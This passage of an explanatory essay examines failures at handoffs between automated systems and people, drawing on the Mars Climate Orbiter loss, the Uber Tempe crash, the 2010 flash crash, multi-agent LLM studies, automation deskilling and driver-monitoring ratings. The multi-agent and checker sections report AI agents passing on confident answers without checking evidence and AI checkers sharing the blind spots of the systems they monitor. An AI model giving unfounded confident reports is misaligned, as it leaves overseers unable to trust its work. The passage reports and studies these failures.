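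Both programs could have passed all their own tests. Programmers usually test a part before the rest is ready, so they write a stand-in for whatever is missing and base it on their own assumptions. The warehouse team wrote its own test orders, so the quantities in them are in cases. Only a test that uses real output from the shop's program would reveal the mistake. These end-to-end tests take a lot of work, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of programs, so that ten programs can form 45 pairs.

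The wine order is a case of mismatched meaning. A gap in duties can also occur, when each system is designed to rely on something else to do a job. For example, BlueCruise's cruise control ignored some stationary vehicles at speeds where Ford did not expect the emergency braking to work either. In a runaway interaction, systems react to each other's output and make it more extreme. If one seller's pricing program always charges 1 percent less than a rival's, and the rival's always charges 20 percent more than the first, both prices will climb until somebody notices.

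### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. The spacecraft had travelled for nine months and vanished while firing its engine to enter orbit around Mars.

On its way to Mars, the Mars Climate Orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to keep its stabilising flywheels from spinning too fast. Each firing nudged it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of the nudge and wrote it to a file, which the navigation software then used to estimate the spacecraft's path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the interface specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds.

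One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. A nudge of 10 pound-force seconds is therefore 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array and kept turning it. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this out, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

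| | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction | 226 km |
| Estimates in the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest survivable altitude | 80 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, and within about a week of starting to use them in April, the navigators noticed that the numbers looked wrong. But they could directly measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to it. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing a formal report. Shortly before arrival, the team also discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but nobody had prepared for one.

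The specification was correct, but the programmers did not follow it, so better documentation would not have saved the orbiter. NASA's board found no sign of an end-to-end test of the ground software. Edward Stone, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, also emphasized the failure to catch the mistake, blaming an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error" (NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*).

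### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

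Uber's system could brake too, but its designers were worried about false alarms. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the system held off for one second, in case the hazard turned out to be false or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies.

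| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle that is not in its path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still not in its path |
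| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system predicts a collision and begins the one-second delay |
| About 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The one-second delay matters less than it appears to, because the system had already used 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds when the delay began. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed the woman's classification, it also discarded the record of her movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into its lane. When it predicted a collision, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limit, though braking hard at once would have reduced the speed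 of impact. The alert was useless because it came 0.2 seconds before impact, and drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's path. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. Without driver input, it avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

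The NTSB listed the operator's failure to watch the road first in its statement of probable cause. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. They also faulted Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators, and said the pedestrian contributed to the crash by crossing the road, possibly while impaired by drugs.

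The operator neglected a clear duty, but Uber had removed a working safeguard and left one person, on a monotonous route, as its only replacement. The technical conflict was not very hard to solve. Before resuming tests that December, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's systems could stay on, and it later phased out the delay.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main US market regulators, described a feedback loop between trading programs.

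At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders' programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

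Such a loop gets out of control when each contract the program sells changes hands more than about 11 times in the next minute, counting the original sale. If each contract changes hands five times, the program's 9 percent leads to trading equal to 45 percent of the current volume a minute later. Added to a steady flow of other trading, this would eventually raise total volume by about 80 percent, where it would settle. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the figure is 108 percent, and both volume and selling grow without limit. Nobody setting up the sale could have known how close the market would come to the threshold.

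At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause interrupted the loop and gave buyers time to return, although it did not correct any of the programs.

The exchange disputed the regulators' account, arguing that the fund's orders were too small a share of trading to explain the fall. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the fall with large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. It is still uncertain how much the fund's orders and Sarao's each contributed. The fund's program apparently worked as its users had instructed, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

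### Teams of AI agents

Developers now often divide a task among several AI agents, with one planning a program, another writing it and a third testing it. The agents pass their work along mostly in ordinary language, which is harder to check than a number in a file.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in 1,642 records of runs by seven such systems into 14 types. Human annotators labelling the same records agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that also labelled records agreed with the humans at 0.77.

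| Class of failure | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats a step that it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent does not pass on a fact that another agent needs |
| Verification | 24% | A tester confirms that a chess program compiles but not that it follows the rules of chess |

Misalignment between agents is the category closest to the failures in this section, and it accounts for about a third of the failures in the paper. Other failures, such as repeating a step, could also occur with a single agent. The exact shares deserve little weight because an earlier version of the paper gave different ones. They also don't measure how often systems fail. A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has the same limitation because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong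 answer.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four team structures in 260 combinations of model, structure and task. They gave every arrangement the same tools and the same limit on total generated text.

| Structure | Error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents whose answers are simply combined | 17.2 | 37.0% |
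| Agents that all debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Agents that report to a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus some direct discussion | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The 17.2 figure estimates, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work the independent agents' coordination failures caused. It does not mean that they failed 17 times as many tasks. Judging by the average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. Error amplification also did not significantly predict a team's performance once the researchers had accounted for other factors.

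The type of task mattered much more. Teams with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where different agents could research filings and news at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see. Dividing the work this way used up text that the agents needed for the task.

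*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that a coordinator limits the spread of errors. In its experiments, errors spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. The two results may be compatible if the effect depends on what the coordinator at the hub does. One that checks each answer can stop an error, while one that only relays answers will pass the error on to everybody.

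Cemri and colleagues used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and Kim and colleagues used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages are probably out of date. The mechanisms seem likelier to persist, because even an excellent model can't use a fact that no other agent has passed on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

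Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If this still holds, better models will make teams of agents less useful for today's tasks, though people will presumably move on to harder ones.

### Whether a checking system solves the problem

These failures show, in part, the need for another system to check the work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that dividing a task among agents provides no redundancy, because each works on a different part and the result needs all of them. If ten agents each get their part right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole is right only about 60 percent of the time. Checking can help. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent left out information it needed at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 percent,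 and a coordinator reduced that rate to 8.3 percent.

A checker helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, 100 of them hard. It gets 5 percent of the ordinary tasks and 55 percent of the hard ones wrong, for a total of 100 errors. The table compares two checkers that would each miss 10 percent of errors if the errors were spread evenly over the tasks.

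| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Missed by a checker that is equally good at both | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Missed by a checker that finds the same tasks hard | 2.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 |

The second checker is still worth having, since it removes two-thirds of the errors. But more than 30 errors remain, whereas multiplying the two average error rates would give an estimate of 10.

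In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that AI models are especially prone to shared failures because they learn from much of the same data, even when different companies build them. Programs written by people also share failures. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with coding agents and also found many shared failures. Another study he cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. His broader claim, that models which write, defend and attack the same software will all fail together, is still a hypothesis.

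People may also rely on a check that does very little, such as the chess tester that only compiled the program. In Tempe, Uber's designers relied on an operator who was watching her phone. An extra safeguard also adds another interface that can fail. At Überlingen, the controller and the collision-avoidance system gave one crew opposite instructions. Kim and colleagues found coordination failures in 1.8 percent of cases with a coordinator alone and 12.4 percent when the agents could also talk directly.

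A different kind of check is less likely to share the original fault. Ghanem suggests conventional analysis software and mathematical proof. Both can catch the types of error they cover regardless of how a model was trained, but neither can detect that the specification is itself wrong. NASA had such a check for the Mars Climate Orbiter. The spacecraft's software calculated the effect of each thruster firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early might have exposed the error.

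## Does more reliable automation make the remaining handoffs more dangerous?

More reliable machines could prevent many of the failures described so far, because those failures began with a machine error. But Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that greater reliability could also leave people worse prepared for the failures that remained. Her argument, which is mainly about process plants such as power stations and chemical works, has five steps.

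1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
2. The operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually includes dealing with abnormal conditions.
3. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
4. People are poor at watching for events that hardly ever happen.
5. The operator therefore has to take over when something has already gone wrong, with little recent practice and little idea of what the plant is doing.

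She wrote that someone in that position needs to be more skilled than average. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

### Are the leftover tasks hard?

Some of the remaining handoffs would be hard for anyone, such as when an airliner loses its speed readings at night. But automation also fails at things people find easy. Most drivers would have seen the stopped Honda in San Antonio if they had been looking, and most could tell a robotaxi which lane the cones have closed. Cases like these become hard mainly because the person was not watching or has only seconds to catch up.

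Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

Her claim about monitoring was probably too strong. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. But in the 1993 complacency experiment, people who had only gauges to watch did well, though faults were far more frequent than in a real cockpit. Supervisors nearly always have other work, so her argument can still hold with the weaker claim that their attention drifts to that work. She was also sceptical of making operators keep a log, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

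### Pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well pilots retain manual flying skills, using 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the automatic aids off. As a group, the pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, though they were somewhat rusty.

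The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one could tune the beacon, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven were wrong by two miles or more about where they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

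The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced it.

| Pilots out of 16 who... | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Worked out the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

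The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France Flight 447. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power, and half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

Manual control held up better than diagnosis and planning, which suggests a correction to Bainbridge, who expected the finer points of control to deteriorate. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, but inattentive pilots might navigate badly regardless of the equipment they were used to.

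The experiment cannot show that automation caused the weaknesses, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group who had flown without it. The copilot had also been told not to volunteer help, as a real copilot would. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the rest. Practice may not help much if airlines rehearse the same few faults.

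### Doctors after using AI

A study of colonoscopy includes the before-and-after comparison that the pilot experiment lacked. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

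One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it. There are several other possible explanations, most of which the researchers raise.

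- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off the waiting list. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors may have been more hurried.
- Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so a change of pace would not show up.
- The patients were different. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but also included more men, which raises it. The analysis adjusted for both, though it could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.
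- Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that could be an unusually good few months followed by ordinary ones.

A further result makes alternative explanations, such as workload or patient mix, more plausible. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they had found earlier without it. Loss of skill could explain that drop only if it outweighed the AI's help. In a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) also concludes that unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain.

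A newer trial in Norway did not find the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. They used a slightly different measure, the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found such polyps in a smaller share of patients after they lost AI than before they had it. The ratios allow for differences between doctors but not between patients.

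| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, after using it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced group's apparent gain seems to come mostly from which doctors did the procedures, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap, so a modest loss of skill is compatible with both studies.

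*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at one Japanese hospital and also found no decline in performance on unassisted procedures. In *Reply to Henry and East*, its researchers wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and method to settle the matter, which seems right. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring unassisted performance, but it is not yet good evidence that using AI for a few months makes experienced doctors worse.

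### Do people recover less well from more capable automation?

Bainbridge's conclusion implies a trade-off, in which automation that does more gives better results on ordinary days and worse ones when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. It rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, have since defended. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, which combines the stages and levels described earlier.)

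The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how consistently performance rose or fell along that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, routine performance tended to improve (an average of 0.51), but performance tended to worsen when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely once a system chose what to do rather than only analysing information, which fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people lose awareness when they stop making the decisions.

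These averages show that recoveries were worse, but not by how much. Only about half of the experiments measured recovery from a complete breakdown. The experiments also varied how much the machine did, which is different from how often it failed. The evidence on reliability comes more from the complacency experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold for real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they had expert operators do realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, and the predicted trade-off did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures were not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple systems may not predict what happens in complex ones.

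Some independent evidence supports the doubters. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe found that workload in a realistic railway-signalling task fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But a signaller facing a late train still has working automation, which is an easier test than losing it. Failing to find an effect among scarce expert operators also does not prove that there is none. The trade-off is well supported for novices on simplified tasks, but its size in professional work is unknown.

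### Endsley's ironies of AI

Mica Endsley argues for a stronger version of the trade-off, which she calls the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extends this to AI and adds five ironies.

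The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, has aged badly. She was writing a few months after ChatGPT appeared and described it as an excellent mimic that rephrased what was in its data. The other four do not depend on AI being weak, and mostly get worse as it improves:

- People find it harder to understand a system that learned its behaviour, particularly if an update changes that behaviour after they have got used to it.
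- They become worse at compensating for its shortcomings, because they can't tell when they have lost track.
- They can't easily see its biases, and its advice shapes the judgement they would use to check it.
- They find it harder to judge how far to trust a system that talks naturally.

The point about losing track has the best evidence. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness hardly matched their scores on objective tests. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent thought Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. Endsley points out that both could be true of the same driver at different moments, but a driver who can't tell which is happening won't know when to pay closer attention.

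### Why total harm can still fall

Even if people do get worse at catching failures as failures become rare, more people will not necessarily get hurt. The numbers below are invented, with each missed failure causing one harm.

| | Failures | Share that people miss | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable system | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More reliable system | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Less reliable system with an exceptionally alert supervisor | 100 | 2% | 2 |

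From the first row to the second, each failure becomes three times as dangerous, yet total harm falls by 70 percent. Total harm rises only if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. If people already miss 20 percent, that share can grow at most fivefold, so making the automation ten times as reliable must reduce harm even if people stop watching altogether.

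The third row shows how the pessimistic conclusion could still be true. If people had been catching 98 percent of failures, switching to the more reliable system would triple the harm. This is most likely where a person was actively doing the task, or nearly so, and the new system is good enough that they stop paying attention but not good enough to work without them.

The result could also reverse if the remaining failures are more severe or if people use the better system far more. Ten times the use would turn 6 harms into 60, although a fair comparison would also count any harm people caused when they did those extra tasks by hand.

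### What the safety records show

Airlines have the longest record. MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The first period includes the crash of Flight 401, and the second includes both 737 MAX crashes. Engines, radar, training and accident investigation also improved over these decades, so nobody can say how much of the roughly 39-fold improvement came from automation. But the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that automating cockpits has made flying more dangerous overall.

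The evidence for colonoscopy covers less time and is weaker. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports an analysis of more than 3 million procedures, in which doctors found more adenomas in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019, and fewer patients developed cancer between examinations. If some doctors lost skill, the loss was too small to show in the overall results. However, much besides AI changed between the two periods.

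Partial driving automation looks less impressive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, and its sister organisation reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. The systems may prevent few crashes, or they may prevent some while inattentive drivers cause as many others. Insurance records can't separate these explanations because they generally don't show whether the system was on. Still, we would expect trouble here from the arithmetic, since an ordinary driver already catches nearly every hazard.

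Driverless cars have done better so far. Waymo's own researchers calculated in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles in only a few cities, the company's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That distance is too short to show much about deaths, because American drivers have roughly one death per 80 million miles and might have had none over the same distance. Crash counts also leave out some of the harm at the remaining handoffs, such as when Waymo cars held up an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

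### Taking people out altogether

It may be better not to ask people to rescue a system when they are so badly placed to do it. Bainbridge accepted this for some cases. She wrote that a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. She also wrote that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Removing the person also forces designers to provide a fallback, whereas Uber's designers in Tempe could assume that the operator would brake.

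In the more reliable system above, people still catch four of the ten failures, so removing them raises the number of harms from six to ten. Removal is worthwhile only if people were causing more than four other harms by stepping in when the machine was right, or if designers build something else that catches those four failures. It could easily be worthwhile in driving, because people also speed, drive drunk and press the wrong pedal. It is less clear for an airliner, which can't pull over.

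Strauch points out in *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, that human error can still affect a system after its operators have gone. People still have to design the system, maintain it and deal with what it can't handle. Robotaxis have no driver to become complacent, but they have remote assistants, and during the blackout crews went out to retrieve stalled cars by hand, a task that nobody had worked out how to automate.

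## Designing displays, alerts and handover procedures

Even driverless cars need people for some tasks, so designers have to make the remaining handoffs easier. Several measures can help, though most create problems of their own.

### Unnoticed changes: alarms and mode displays

The half-second chime on Flight 401 stopped whether or not anyone had heard it. On later airliners, US certification rules require a visual and an audible warning when the autopilot disengages, and the sound must differ from every other cockpit warning. If the autopilot disengages by itself, the sound generally continues until a pilot presses a button. This is a positive response, an action that shows somebody has noticed.

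The evidence for disconnection alarms comes mostly from accidents. On Air France Flight 447, the alarm partly worked. The crew heard it and took over at once, but it could not indicate what was wrong or what to do next. Pilots can also learn to silence a familiar alarm before thinking about it.

An alarm can mislead a crew if it has two meanings. In August 2005, ground engineers left the cabin-pressure selector of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on manual, and the crew did not notice. A horn sounded as the aircraft climbed without pressurising. On the ground, the same horn warned that the aircraft was not set up for take-off, and the crew apparently thought they were hearing that warning. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died.

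Most airliners show mode changes on a strip of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display. The strip shows active modes in one colour and those armed to follow in another, and a box surrounds a new mode for about ten seconds. Such a display could have warned the MD-88 captain that his aircraft would no longer level off, provided he looked at it and understood it.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude much more than the mode display. They frequently failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes they read a mode without working out what it meant for the flight. In an earlier experiment, *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter signaled uncommanded mode changes with a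 vibration on the pilot's wrist. Pilots detected more of these changes, and sooner, than with the visual display alone. But a vibration can convey only a little information, and a cockpit with many of them would have the same problem as one with many chimes.

Ships that people supervise from shore need similar displays. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains. This might prevent overload, but each adjustment is another mode change that the operator didn't command and has to follow.

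### Inattention: monitoring the driver

A driver monitoring system uses cameras or steering-wheel sensors to judge whether a driver is attentive, and alerts the driver if not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating these systems, along with other safeguards for Level 2 automation, in March 2024. To test them, its engineers cover the camera, obscure the driver's face, and have the driver look down or, in hands-free cars, hold a foam block about the size of a phone. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports the results for 14 systems.

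| Safeguard | What IIHS requires | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects a driver whose eyes are off the road or whose hands aren't ready | 0 of 14 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedures | Starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help, and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
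| Safety features | Won't run with seat belts undone, or with emergency braking or lane-departure prevention off | 3 of 14 |

One system was rated acceptable overall, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The best, Lexus Teammate, began alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Every safeguard worked well in at least one system, so the technology for a good rating already existed. The ratings cover cars from 2021 to 2024 and may not describe later software. IIHS (2026) lists no newer safeguard ratings among its news items from May to October.

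One of the 14 was BlueCruise on the 2021–24 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both of the fatal crashes described earlier. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rated its attention reminders good, its driver monitoring acceptable, and the system poor overall. The reminder test seems to have missed the flaw that mattered in San Antonio, because the test driver looked away continuously, while the San Antonio driver kept glancing back, which reset the alert timer. The foam block test was a better predictor, since BlueCruise failed to detect that the test driver's hands were occupied, and the Philadelphia driver was apparently holding a phone.

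Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, expects a car to warn a driver who looks away for 3 seconds at a stretch, or whose repeated short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The San Antonio driver would probably have exceeded the second limit, unless a long enough look at the road had reset the count.

Euro NCAP also grades assisted driving as a whole, and caps a car's score for assistance at its score for keeping the driver engaged. This rule fits the evidence on complacency, since very capable assistance gives drivers more reason to stop watching. In the first round in 2020, the Tesla Model 3 did very well on assistance and emergency backup but poorly on engagement, and received "Moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

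### Do the alerts change what drivers do?

Ratings of what a car does don't measure how its owner adapts to it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added beeps, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

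The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), about half of the warnings came while a driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26 percent, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent.

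Around the time of each alert, drivers spent more time looking away, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel, even though the alerts were very successful when judged by escalations alone. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop the warning, usually by nudging the wheel. People therefore learn to do whatever turns an alert off, so requiring a proper look at the road instead of a nudge may at least teach them to look.

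The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what the same people would have done without alerts. The sample was small, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. A companion study of 29 people driving Volvos found that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more with partial automation on. The group whose cars had updated attention reminders was still distracted more than 30 percent of the time. Neither study measured crashes, so it is uncertain whether better monitoring prevents them.

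### Late takeover: earlier warnings and shared steering

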